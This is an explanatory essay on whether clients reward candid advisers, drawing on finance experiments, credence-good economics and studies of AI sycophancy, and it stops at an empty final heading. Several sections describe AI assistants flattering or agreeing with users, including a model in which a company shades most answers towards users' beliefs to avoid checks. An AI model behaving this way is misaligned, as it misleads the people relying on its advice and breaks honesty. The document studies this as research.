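# Will people pay for advisers who tell them unwelcome things?

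## What is candid advice, and how can demand for it be measured?

Candid advice states the adviser's best judgement, whether or not the client will like it. Financial advisers, doctors, auditors and management consultants all claim to offer it. AI assistants now advise people on many of the same questions, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. In most of these markets, the person who may need to hear that they are wrong also chooses, rates or pays the adviser. Economists have long asked how this affects the advice people get, and computer scientists have more recently asked the same about AI.

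Suppose an investor wants to move her savings into whichever share fund did best last year. Her adviser has decent grounds for thinking this is a mistake. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard* for the end of 2025, only 4.5% of funds investing in large companies stayed in the top half of performers over five years, fewer than expected by chance. That figure covers the top half rather than the single best fund, but it gives her little reason to expect last year's winner to win again.

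An adviser is being candid if he tells a client that he would not buy the fund she wants, and explains why. If he added that only a fool chases last year's winner, he would be harsher but no more candid, because his judgement would be the same. If he instead praised her research and sold her the fund, he would be catering, which means shaping advice to fit what the client already believes or wants. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI assistant caters through agreement, one-sided arguments or flattery.

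His warning is also unwelcome advice, meaning advice that contradicts what the client believes, hopes or wants to do. Economists call what she believed before hearing him her prior. Unwelcome advice can be candid but bad, as it would be if he sincerely thought she should put everything into one oil company. If he steers her away from the fund because a rival fund pays him a commission, his unwelcome advice may be right, but it isn't candid. Counting an adviser's disagreements is a poor way to measure his candour, because a candid adviser would have agreed with her plan if it had been sound.

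Judging whether advice is candid requires comparing what the adviser said with what he thought, which outsiders rarely know. Experimenters mostly get round this by fixing what the adviser says. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) hired actors to play financial advisers and read scripts. Some scripts recommended low-fee index funds, which simply follow the market, and others recommended managers who pick stocks. Viewers who disagreed with the script heard unwelcome advice, but no viewer heard candid advice in the strict sense, because the actors weren't reporting their own judgement. The same problem arises when researchers instruct an AI assistant to challenge its users. Someone who dislikes a machine that objects on instruction might still value an adviser who objects only when he has a reason, and this kind of experiment can't detect that.

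Tone is easier to isolate. Schoar and Sun asked viewers to rate the adviser's likeability and the quality of the advice separately. In a *Science* study reported by The Decoder, researchers gave an AI assistant either a warm, human-sounding style or a neutral, machine-like one to see whether style changed its influence on people's judgements. Unless a study separates tone from content, a low score for a critic might mean that clients reject the criticism, or only that they dislike the way it was delivered.

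### Why the client cannot simply check

The investor hired an adviser because she knows less than he does, so she has trouble judging his advice. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that a buyer who knew enough to measure the value of a piece of information would already have the information. He was writing about doctors, but he extended the point to most professionals.

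Services of this sort are credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality well even after using them. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and the taste of a meal after eating it, but she may never find out whether a car repair was the right one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that breaks down and needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs again, and the customer can't tell that a far cheaper repair would have worked. A customer who can diagnose the fault herself may not have this problem. In line with this, the paper cites a Swiss finding that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

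Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two ways economists use the term "credence good". In one, customers don't know what they need but do notice how well off they are afterwards, as with car repairs. In the other, customers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. Advice can have both problems. An investor doesn't know which fund she needs, and if she follows her adviser's suggestion and her savings grow by 6% in a year, she still doesn't know whether the suggestion was good, because one year of returns is mostly noise. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, note that for long-term problems such as retirement saving, households and researchers learn slowly whether the advice was good, so better advisers may go unrewarded.

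Arrow's point has a limit, because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. The investor could not have worked out how often winning funds keep winning, but once her adviser mentions it she can look it up in ten minutes. Advice with reasons is therefore less of a credence good than a bare verdict. Some answers, such as whether a sum is right, are also much easier to check than others, such as whether to leave a job.

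### Who chooses, who pays and who reads

The investor chooses her own adviser, pays for his advice and is the only person who acts on it. Other clients are in quite different positions.

| Client | Who chooses the adviser | Who pays | Who reads the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | The investor | The investor, through fees or through commissions built into products | The investor |
| Patient | The patient, often within an insurer's or health service's limits | Often an insurer or the state, in whole or part | The patient, sometimes also an insurer or employer |
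| Audited company | The board or its audit committee, often with managers' influence | The company | Shareholders, lenders and regulators |
| Manager hiring a consultant | The manager | The manager's employer | The manager, often also the board or staff |
| AI user | The user or an employer | The user, an employer, or nobody directly where the service is free | Usually the user alone |

The last column probably matters most. A third-party reader relies on the adviser's verdict but isn't the client, like a lender who studies a company's audit report. The company's managers might prefer a lenient auditor, but if lenders distrust lenient auditors and charge more for loans, the company has a reason to pay for a strict one. A patient who wants a sick note is in a similar position, because employers give little weight to notes from a doctor who signs anything. The investor and the typical AI user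 have no such reader, so any demand for candour has to come from them, either because they want it for its own sake or because they want the better decisions it brings.

How advisers are paid also makes demand for candour harder to measure. Reuter and Schoar explain that many brokers earn commissions from the fund companies whose products they sell, while other advisers take a percentage of the client's assets. Investors whose brokers earn commissions still pay through higher costs, but they may not realise it. A manager who hires consultants is spending the firm's money, so a large consulting bill is weak evidence of how much he personally values candour.

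### From ratings to real money

Researchers have measured clients' demand for candid advice in at least five ways. Some rely more on stated preference (what people say they want), and others more on revealed preference (what their choices and spending show).

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for instance, participants rated the quality of an AI's responses to personal conflicts. People rate advice before they know whether it was right, so they may give high scores to agreeable advice that they would have marked down had they known it was wrong. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment to test this. They plan to have 800 American adults answer multiple-choice questions and, on 30 of them,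 see an AI answer that may agree or disagree with theirs and may be right or wrong. Everyone will rate the AI's answers out of five stars, but half will learn the correct answer before rating and half only afterwards. If those who learn it first give lower ratings to wrong but agreeable answers, then much of the apparent taste for agreement comes from people believing those answers are right.

A stated intention to return tells us a little more about demand, because it concerns future behaviour. In the same 2025 experiments, participants reported how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. But they did not have to act on their answers, which they gave straight after the conversation, when any pleasure or annoyance was fresh. People who say they will return to an honest adviser may not do so.

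Some laboratory choices fall between stated intention and real behaviour. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then selected the one they would most want to continue with. Such a choice is a better measure than separate ratings because people have to give something up. Conlon and Schwardmann added a consequence. After each chat, they asked participants whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one, and for a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices could take effect. The stakes were small, but a careless answer could leave someone with the chatbot they liked less. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one, so they measured demand for extra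 sycophancy and did not test how people would respond to a blunt critic.

Actual retention, meaning whether the client is still there a year later, is harder to fake, but it misleads when clients stay out of inertia. Moving a pension or medical records is a nuisance, and many clients stay with an adviser whose advice they ignore. Departures are ambiguous too. A company that drops its auditor after a bad report may be opinion shopping (changing experts to get a more favourable verdict), or it may have found a cheaper auditor.

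Hiring a new adviser is a deliberate choice, so inertia can't explain it. But clients usually hire before hearing any advice, and choose based on price, reputation or a pleasant first meeting. A hire is good evidence of demand for candour only if the client knew that the adviser often disagreed with clients.

Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something, is at the top of the ranking. To measure it properly, economists put real money at stake. A common method asks the participant to name a top price and then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one named, the participant buys at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Participants do best by naming the true maximum they would pay, because a lower figure risks missing a worthwhile purchase and a higher one risks paying more than the item is worth to them. Caprini and colleagues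 planned to measure willingness to pay for an AI matched to each person's ratings.

Even this measure has a serious flaw, which is the problem Arrow described. A client who can't judge advice can't price it either, so what she will pay shows only what she thinks candour is worth to her, which may be far from its actual value. She may also refuse a visible fee because she believes that advice is normally free, a belief that Reuter and Schoar attribute to clients with a limited understanding of finance. Low willingness to pay for a critic still hurts his business, but it is weak evidence that the client would be better off without him.

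### Weak demand or weak supply?

Suppose a researcher obtains every recommendation that the financial advisers in one city made last year and finds that they hardly ever contradicted a client. One explanation is that clients leave advisers who contradict them, and the remaining advisers have learnt to keep quiet. Another is that clients would welcome a warning, but the advisers earn commissions on the funds the clients ask for. The records would look the same in both cases, but a ban on commissions might help in the second and do nothing in the first.

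Market data on advice have a selection problem because researchers usually see only the advice that survives after advisers and clients have both shaped it. Schoar and Sun add that when a client accepts such advice, nobody can tell whether it convinced her or matched what she already believed. The clients are also a selected group. People who distrust advisers or expect a lecture may never book an appointment, so their preferences don't appear in the records.

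In a mystery-shopping study, trained people pose as clients, so researchers can hold the demand side fixed and observe what advisers offer. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) gave their shoppers different portfolios. Some reflected mistakes that were profitable for the adviser, such as chasing last year's returns, while others, such as index funds with very low fees, ran against the adviser's interest. An adviser who only feared displeasing clients should go along with every portfolio, while one who wanted fees should object to the cheap ones. Advisers pushed expensive funds even on shoppers who already held good, cheap portfolios, which suggests that fees motivated them. This doesn't rule out client demand as a cause, because advisers treat shoppers the way experience with real clients has taught them to. Schoar (2025) still lists, as a demand-side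 question, whether clients' existing beliefs constrain what advisers can tell them.

Answering that requires the reverse experiment, in which the researcher controls the advice and observes the client's response. Schoar and Sun recorded what each participant already believed about investing, then assigned the videos at random, so that some people heard their own view and others heard the opposite. They would have struggled to do this in a real advisory firm, where advisers are reluctant to challenge clients and the firm would worry about liability. Because the assignment was random, a difference in ratings between the two groups reflects how clients respond to contradiction, not which advisers had stayed in business.

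Conlon and Schwardmann applied the same logic to AI, measuring supply, demand, and the selection of users separately. For supply, they sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and compared how sycophantic the replies were. For demand, they randomly assigned chatbots to participants and collected the ratings and reuse choices described above. For selection, they asked participants before each decision whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with an AI, to test whether people seek advice where it is most likely to mislead them.

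Both experiments are controlled, but they involve only brief contact with an adviser. Schoar and Sun's participants watched a stranger on video for four to six minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chats lasted four minutes at most. No participant had known the adviser for years or seen one of the adviser's warnings prove right. If clients come to value a critic only after he has saved them from something, these experiments would understate the demand for candour. Data on real clients could capture that demand, but would still have the selection problem.

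## Why might clients mark down advisers who disagree with them?

Suppose an investor wants last year's best fund, her adviser warns her against it, and she gives him two stars out of five. She may have disliked the warning. She may have decided, without any ill feeling, that an adviser who can't see what is good about the fund isn't much good. She may have checked his figures, which she wouldn't have done if he had agreed with her, and found a mistake. Or she may have needed a letter endorsing the fund to show her fellow trustees of a family trust, and he wouldn't write one.

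These four explanations are taste, inference, scrutiny and use. Any of them can lead the client to give a two-star rating, but what would make her value an adviser who disagrees with her depends on which one applies.

### Taste: bad news is unpleasant

In standard economics, information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. People can ignore useless information, so they should give up nothing to avoid it unless ignorance brings some strategic advantage. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review many cases in which people do give something up to avoid information. In one experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two types of herpes. 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, which most of them thought more serious. Eil and Rao gave people early hints about how they had scored on an IQ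 test or how attractive others found them. Those who got disappointing hints were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to see it. People also seek out good news they already have. When the stock market is up, investors log in to their accounts several times over a weekend, although the market is closed and they can learn nothing new after the first login.

The herpes experiment is strong evidence because real money was at stake and doubts about the test can't easily explain the result. A participant who thought the test was unreliable could have taken the $10 and ignored the answer. Some may have avoided the result for strategic reasons, such as not wanting to have to tell a partner. Still, 84% of participants weren't willing to give up $10 to avoid even the more frightening result.

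Avoidance appears to be more common in medicine generally. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six datasets covering more than 560,000 people, and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24% for diabetes, 29% for cancer, 32% for HIV and about 40% for Huntington's and Alzheimer's diseases, which are incurable. This pattern suggests that people avoid bad news less when they can act on it, though the estimates overlap and the Alzheimer's estimate rests on only three studies. The definition of avoidance also includes staying away from doctors and not returning for results, which people may do for reasons other than dread. People who trusted the medical system less avoided information more.

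None of this shows that people punish the person who brings bad news. A patient can dread a diagnosis and still respect the doctor who gives it. An older experiment that Golman and colleagues describe comes closer to showing it. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups rated the study that contradicted them as lower in quality and less convincing. They may have done so because they disliked its conclusion, but they may also have had a more respectable reason.

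### Inference: agreement looks like skill

A woman who is sure of her weight will distrust a bathroom scale that shows ten kilos more. This is reasonable, because she has good reason to think the reading is wrong, and a wrong reading is evidence of a bad scale. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) builds a theory of news on this reasoning. Its consumers are Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. If they are unsure how good a newspaper is, they will think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone, including the readers, worse off.

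A simple example shows how large the effect can be. A client faces a question with two possible answers, such as whether to buy a flat or keep renting. A skilled adviser gets such questions right 90% of the time and a weak one 60%, and the client thinks her adviser is equally likely to be either. Her own hunch is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's.

A skilled adviser will agree with the client 66% of the time, because both will be right 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). The same calculation gives 54% for a weak adviser. So out of 100 skilled and 100 weak advisers, 120 would agree with her, and 66 of those (55%) would be skilled. Of the 80 who disagreed, only 34 (42.5%) would be skilled.

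| What the client learns | Chance he is skilled, if she thinks her hunch is right 70% of the time | Chance he is skilled, if she thinks it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| He agrees with her | 55% | 59% |
| He disagrees with her | 42.5% | 30% |
| The truth, and he was right | 60% | 60% |
| The truth, and he was wrong | 20% | 20% |

The more confident a client is, the more she marks down an adviser who disagrees with her, whether or not her confidence is justified. Once she learns the truth, though, her hunch no longer affects how she judges him. An adviser who was right gets 60% even if he contradicted her when she was certain.

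Advisers who disagree are therefore safer when clients find out who was right. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that a skilled adviser's analysis contradicts a hunch that is right 70% of the time. He will be right in about 79% of such cases. If the client never learns the truth, she will put the chance that he is skilled at 42.5% if he speaks up and 55% if he goes along with her. If she always learns it, her estimate will average 52% if he speaks up and only 28% if he goes along. So speaking up is better for his reputation if she learns the truth in more than about 35% of cases. If she wrongly believes that her hunch is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 55%. These figures assume that she takes whatever he says as his honest opinion. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory similarly predicts less slant when consumers get independent evidence of the truth. With a credence good,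 however, clients may get that evidence late or not at all.

One might expect a client to sort out the good advisers over many years, even without seeing the truth. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025, show why she may not. In their theory, people judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they believe to be unbiased. Accuracy is the correlation between a source's reports and the truth, and bias is the correlation of its errors with a political position. In the long run,

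trust in a source = its true accuracy + (own bias × the source's bias) ÷ accuracy of own reasoning.

Suppose a reader's own reasoning has an accuracy of only 0.2 and a small bias of 0.1. If a source has an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 in the same direction, her trust in it will be 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2, or 0.75. She will trust it more than an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.7. If her own reasoning had an accuracy of 0.8, her trust in the biased source would be only 0.56. The distortion is worst for people who can't judge the matter well themselves, who also have the most reason to hire an adviser. However, the theory concerns politics and news, and a client who occasionally saw how things turned out would have a better way to judge advisers than her own reasoning.

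Newspaper data fit this account. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *What Drives Media Slant*, estimated demand for American daily newspapers and found that readers have an economically significant preference for news slanted towards their own ideology. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less. These findings don't prove the account, because sales would look the same whether readers enjoy agreeable news or think it more accurate.

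### Scrutiny: people check what surprises them

A provider might drift towards agreeing with clients even if they never rewarded it for doing so. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show how this could happen with an AI assistant. In their theory, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is but wants to hide that it is less reliable on the user's topic.

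Suppose a homeowner expects a loft conversion to add £20,000 to the value of her house. An assistant should depart far from her figure only if it has strong evidence, so an answer far from hers is a sign of reliability. If the assistant's best estimate is £30,000, the company therefore gains by having it give a higher figure, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Checking by users reduces this exaggeration but never removes it. With one set of parameter values that Cheng and Reshidi use, the answer would be about £38,000 if users never checked, £31,900 if they checked a quarter of all answers, and £30,600 if they checked every one.

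The result changes if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check is bad for a weak assistant even when it answers honestly, because its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what users already believe. If users never check unsurprising answers, and the rate of checking rises towards a quarter for very surprising ones, the company does best by shading about 85% of answers towards the user's view. The sycophancy fades as the assistant's real reliability on the topic approaches what the company advertises.

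Cheng and Reshidi derived this result mathematically and did not measure how often users check advice. Their assumption is plausible, and checking selectively may even be rational. For example, if someone's boss will blame her only for mistakes that depart from the usual practice, she should check advice to depart from it most carefully. Human advisers could face a similar problem. If the investor looks up only the claims she dislikes, she will catch a candid adviser's errors but miss a flatterer's.

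In the theory, the inference penalty also depends on the kind of question. When there are only two possible answers, a weak adviser who reports what he finds will choose the unlikely one too often, so disagreement suggests weakness. But when the client wants an estimate of a quantity, disagreement can suggest strength, because a weak adviser who knows his limits stays near the client's figure. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe a related motive in organisations, where people may defy an instruction so that others will think they are capable.

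### Use: the client needs something to show

Sometimes the client wants a report to show to someone else. A seller who wants a high valuation of her house may privately agree that it is worth less, but she needs the figure for a buyer or a lender. A company's managers may want an audit report for the same reason. Such a client may like the candid adviser, think him competent, and even ask for his real opinion in private, but she will hire someone else to write the report.

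Suppose clients mark down disagreement because they want advice they can show to others. Third-party readers trust strict advisers more, so a client might also pay extra for a strict adviser and then press him to make an exception for her.

The four mechanisms can be told apart by who gets the low marks, and by what happens once the truth is out.

| Mechanism | Whom the client marks down | If the critic turns out to have been right |
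|---|---|---|
| Taste | Anyone with bad news, however skilled | She may still resent him |
| Inference | Advisers who contradict a hunch she is confident in | She raises her opinion of him |
| Scrutiny | Advisers whose surprising claims fail a check | She had no reason to mark him down |
| Use | Advisers who refuse her the verdict she needs | She still prefers a lenient one, unless her readers find out too |

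Caprini and colleagues' planned experiment, in which half the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, tests inference against taste. The two can't always be separated cleanly, because people's wishes affect what they believe. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Babcock and others in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute and earned money for predicting the judge's ruling accurately. Those who learnt their role before reading the case were far more biased than those who learnt it afterwards. An investor who badly wants to buy a fund may likewise become too sure that it is good, and then logically doubt an adviser who says otherwise.

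### How advisers respond

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that advisers can be penalised for disagreeing, and so try to avoid it, even when their boss has no wish for flattery. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. Her employee can produce a better estimate than hers if he works hard, and she wants to reward that effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can only compare his estimate with her own and pay him more when the two are close. If he can guess her figure, he then has a reason to move his report towards it.

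Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, because an employee on a flat salary has less reason to work but also less reason to slant his report. But Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that firms don't have to choose, because a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their solution may not help an ordinary client much. A firm can design a contract, but a client who leaves a star rating is crudely rewarding advice for sounding right to her, which is what causes the problem.

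In Prendergast's theory the employee fears looking lazy or incompetent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who fears looking biased. In one of his examples, an investor is deciding how much to put into a risky asset. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants, but a biased one has surplus stock of the asset to sell. Suppose half of all advisers are honest and judge the asset correctly 90% of the time, while the rest always recommend it. If an adviser recommends the asset and it does well, the chance that she is honest still falls from 50% to 47%, because biased advisers recommend a good asset every time and honest ones only 90% of the time. If it does badly, the chance falls to 9%. An adviser who warns against the asset must be honest, because biased advisers never do so.

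So an honest adviser who thinks the asset is good has a reason to say that it isn't. She may care about her reputation only because she wants the investor to listen to her next time. But an investor who understands this will discount her warnings too, and Morris shows that if she cares enough about the future, her advice conveys no information at all. Suspicion also restrains biased advisers and helps clients identify them, and Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the costs.

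Visible outcomes protect a critic whose skill clients doubt, but Morris's result implies that they don't always protect one whose motives clients doubt. A surgeon who tells a reluctant patient that he needs an operation stands to earn money from it, and a good recovery won't prove that the money didn't influence the advice. Clients have less reason to doubt the motives of an adviser who talks them out of a purchase that would have earned him a commission, because an adviser who only wanted the commission would have kept quiet.

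### When disagreement is worth paying for

On the standard view, information is worth only the improvement it makes to decisions, which is a strong argument for advisers who disagree. The client in the earlier example has a hunch that is right 70% of the time. Her adviser may be skilled or weak, so on average he is right 75% of the time. If she always follows him, she gains five percentage points, and with £10,000 at stake his advice is worth £500 to her. All of that value comes from the 40% of cases in which he disagrees, because in the rest she does what she would have done anyway. An adviser who always agreed with her would therefore be worth nothing. If she knew that her adviser was skilled, his advice would be worth £2,000.

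She can therefore rate him lower even when it is in her interest to keep him. When he disagrees, she should lower her estimate of his skill to 42.5%, but she should also take his advice, which now has a 56% chance of being right. She should still hire him again, because even at the lower estimate he would be right about 73% of the time. A researcher who saw only the rating would conclude that she didn't want him.

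The argument fails for a client who thinks her hunch is right 90% of the time. If the adviser disagreed, she would still be 75% sure she was right and would ignore him, so she has no reason to pay for his advice. That is the right decision if her confidence is justified, but if her hunch is really right only 70% of the time, she is turning down the £500. Rational demand for critics should therefore be strongest among people who know they are unsure, have a lot at stake and have grounds to think the adviser is skilled.

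Advisers may also fear the client's reaction more than they need to. In *Surprisingly Good Talk*, Dungan and Epley (2024) studied recalled, imagined, simulated and real confrontations. They found that people overestimate how negatively others will respond, partly because they pay too much attention to what might go wrong. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen reached a similar conclusion about honesty, according to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*. In one of their experiments, described in UChicago News's *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, participants had to give honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

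If professional advisers make the same mistake, some will withhold warnings that their clients would have accepted, and so never find out that they were wrong. But these experiments measured expectations and reactions, and none involved a client deciding whether to keep paying. Levine and Cohen's participants were also talking to people who knew them well and had little reason to question the participants' skill or motives. The investor, by contrast, has known her adviser for an hour and can find another one tomorrow.

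## Do investors reward financial advisers who contradict them?

Financial advice is useful for studying this question because the evidence mostly favours one side of a common disagreement. Many investors want to pick promising shares or talented fund managers (active investing), but most academic research suggests that ordinary investors do better by holding cheap index funds (passive investing). A researcher can therefore contradict some people with advice that is probably right and others with advice that is probably wrong.

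Schoar and Sun did this with their scripted videos at MIT and Harvard between June and November 2012 (the latest version of their paper is from December 2025). About 500 people from the Boston area, most of them graduates, ranked seven elements of an investment strategy, such as diversification, low fees, picking good stocks and timing the market. Schoar and Sun used the rankings to divide them into those who leaned towards stock-picking and those who leaned towards index funds. About half of each group, chosen at random, then watched the index-fund video, and the rest watched the stock-picking one. Afterwards they rated the advice and the adviser, ranked the seven elements again and chose one of six portfolios. They could win $3,000 invested in the portfolio they chose.

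### A small penalty for the advice, none for the adviser

Schoar and Sun asked viewers to rate on a nine-point scale how much they agreed with an adviser's recommendation. Viewers rated advice that contradicted their earlier view 0.64 points lower than advice that matched it, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. That is a modest drop, given that people naturally agree less with advice that contradicts what they already believe. The results were similar when Schoar and Sun asked how convincing the advice was.

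Contradiction had no significant effect on how likeable or competent viewers found the adviser, so there is little evidence here that clients resent advisers who disagree with them or take agreement as a sign of skill.

The penalty is also uneven across groups, which the average doesn't show. Each rating below is the difference from the first group's rating, estimated for viewers with average confidence in their own knowledge.

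| Viewer leaned towards | Video recommended | Rating of the advice | Chose an index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-picking | Stock-picking | Baseline | 25% |
| Stock-picking | Index funds | −0.02 | 81% |
| Index funds | Index funds | +0.55 | 94% |
| Index funds | Stock-picking | −0.72 | 49% |

Stock-pickers rated the video that contradicted them about the same as the one that agreed with them. Nearly all of the penalty for contradiction came from people who already favoured index funds and heard someone argue for stock-picking. Stock-pickers may have marked the opposing video down for contradicting them but up for making a better case, since viewers in general rated the advice to buy index funds 0.64 points higher. Either way, an adviser who corrected a mistaken client lost almost nothing in ratings. After adjusting for financial literacy and other characteristics, Schoar and Sun estimated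 a loss of 0.25 to 0.37 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

### People followed advice they had marked down

Excluding the few who declined to choose a portfolio, the index-fund video made stock-pickers 58 percentage points more likely to pick an index fund. The stock-picking video made people who favoured index funds 47 points more likely to pick an active one. This second group had given the lowest ratings of all, yet about half still followed the adviser's recommendation, so judging the stock-picking video by its ratings would have badly underestimated its influence.

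Contradiction also changed viewers' beliefs. On a scale from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive), it moved stock-pickers 3.1 points towards index funds and index-fund supporters 1.6 points towards stock-picking, both measured against stock-pickers who heard their own view. Some viewers may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but answers to a separate question about whether it is possible to beat the market were broadly consistent with these shifts.

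The portfolio choice involved real money, but it was an easy test of the adviser's influence. Schoar and Sun arranged the six portfolios in three pairs, each with an active fund and an index fund that had similar risk and similar returns after fees. Judging by the charts they saw, viewers had nothing to lose by following the adviser. They also chose minutes after watching the video, and the university laboratory setting may have made the adviser seem more authoritative.

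### Who minds being contradicted?

Viewers who answered at least six of eight financial questions correctly rated advice 1.2 points lower when it contradicted them. The rest rated it 0.2 points lower, too little to distinguish from zero. Among the high scorers, the reduction grew by about half a point for each standard deviation of extra confidence in their own knowledge, but confidence made no clear difference among the lower scorers.

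The literate viewers could be persuaded, but mainly towards index funds. Those who leaned towards stock-picking moved 2.8 points towards index funds after hearing the case for them, while those who already favoured index funds moved only 0.85 points the other way. The corresponding shifts among less literate viewers were 3.3 and 2.3 points, so either video could persuade them.

The clients who most need correcting seem the least likely to punish an adviser for candour. But if they find a bad argument about as persuasive as a good one, they won't prefer a candid adviser to a salesman either, so he may earn nothing from his candour.

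Schoar and Sun also asked viewers how likely they would be to return to the adviser with their own money, and the answers fit the same pattern, though they are stated intentions rather than choices. Financially literate viewers were about 0.7 points less willing to return to an adviser who had recommended stock-picking. But people who favoured index funds were no more willing to return to an adviser who agreed with them than stock-pickers were to return to one who agreed with them, and Schoar and Sun infer that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. There may be an innocent reason for this, since an investor who learns that she can buy a cheap fund and leave it alone may not need another appointment.

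Viewers also rewarded advisers for earning a flat fee rather than a commission. In some videos the adviser said he or she earned a flat fee, in others a commission on sales, and in the rest the adviser didn't mention pay. Viewers rated the flat-fee adviser's recommendation 0.55 points higher than the commission earner's, a gap nearly as large as the one between agreement and contradiction. Their beliefs also moved further towards the flat-fee adviser's advice, by 1.7 points, compared with 0.94 for the commission earner's. The effect was stronger among less literate viewers, perhaps because they couldn't judge the argument and relied on the adviser's motives instead.

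Index funds have become much more familiar since 2012. According to Schoar and Sun, passive strategies accounted for 13% of American fund assets in 2005 and 46% in 2022, so an adviser who recommends index funds today probably contradicts fewer clients.

### Advisers argue back when it pays them

If clients punish correction so lightly, we would expect advisers to correct them often. Mullainathan and colleagues tested this by sending trained shoppers to advisers, posing as clients with one of four portfolios. The first group had 30% of their portfolio in sectors that had recently done well and asked about putting in more. The second had 30% in shares of their supposed employer. The third held a sensible mix of index funds. The fourth, included for comparison, held only cash and savings certificates and asked for general advice. In slides from 2025, Schoar counts 456 visits in the Boston and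 New York areas.

The advisers suggested changing the shopper's current strategy in 67% of visits and encouraged more of the same in only 13%. But their objections showed a bias against index funds. Compared with shoppers who were chasing returns, those with index funds were 28 percentage points less likely to hear encouragement and 40 points more likely to hear the adviser argue against their strategy. Advisers recommended actively managed funds in half of the visits and index funds in a tenth.

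The advisers' pay explains this pattern better than a wish to please clients or give good advice. A client who moves between fashionable sectors generates sales, while one who holds index funds generates very few. Evidently these advisers were willing to risk annoying a prospective client when doing so could earn them money.

The advisers may not have risked much by contradicting the shoppers. After 70% of visits, the shoppers said they would go back to the adviser with their own money, although most had just been advised to invest differently. But the researchers had assigned the shoppers their portfolios, and people are unlikely to be hurt by criticism of investments they didn't choose. So we can't infer much from the 70% about investors who chose their own.

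Better evidence of catering comes from real clients. In *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (2018), Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues read the minutes of about 17,000 meetings at a large German bank. The law had required advisers to write these minutes since 2010. The bank's advisers normally recommended funds from a standard list. About 8% of clients proposed an investment of their own at least once, such as a Jamaican bond, and the advisers then departed markedly from the list. These clients ended up with less diversified portfolios and worse returns for the risk they took. In the bank's surveys, they were about as satisfied as clients who accepted the standard advice.

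Clients with their own ideas were more active and more tolerant of risk to begin with, so the bank's records can't fully separate the effect of the adviser's willingness to please from that of the client's own taste. The satisfaction result also compares clients whose advisers gave way with clients who never asked, so it doesn't show how the first group would have felt if their advisers had refused.

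Hackethal and colleagues describe a field experiment by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar in which customers told Indian life insurance agents which product they thought they needed. Some customers were mistaken, but the agents catered to their beliefs even when the more suitable product would have earned a higher commission. Greed alone doesn't easily explain this, unless the agents thought they would lose the sale by disagreeing and preferred a smaller commission to none.

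These findings suggest that it matters how firmly the client asks. The American shoppers asked for an opinion, which left advisers free to steer them. A client who has already picked her Jamaican bond can buy it elsewhere, so an adviser who refuses her loses the sale. Advisers may also gain from agreeing early. Hackethal and colleagues report that in an online experiment by Agnew and others, advisers who began by telling people what they expected to hear seemed more trustworthy and competent, whatever the quality of their later advice.

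### Two other explanations for bad advice

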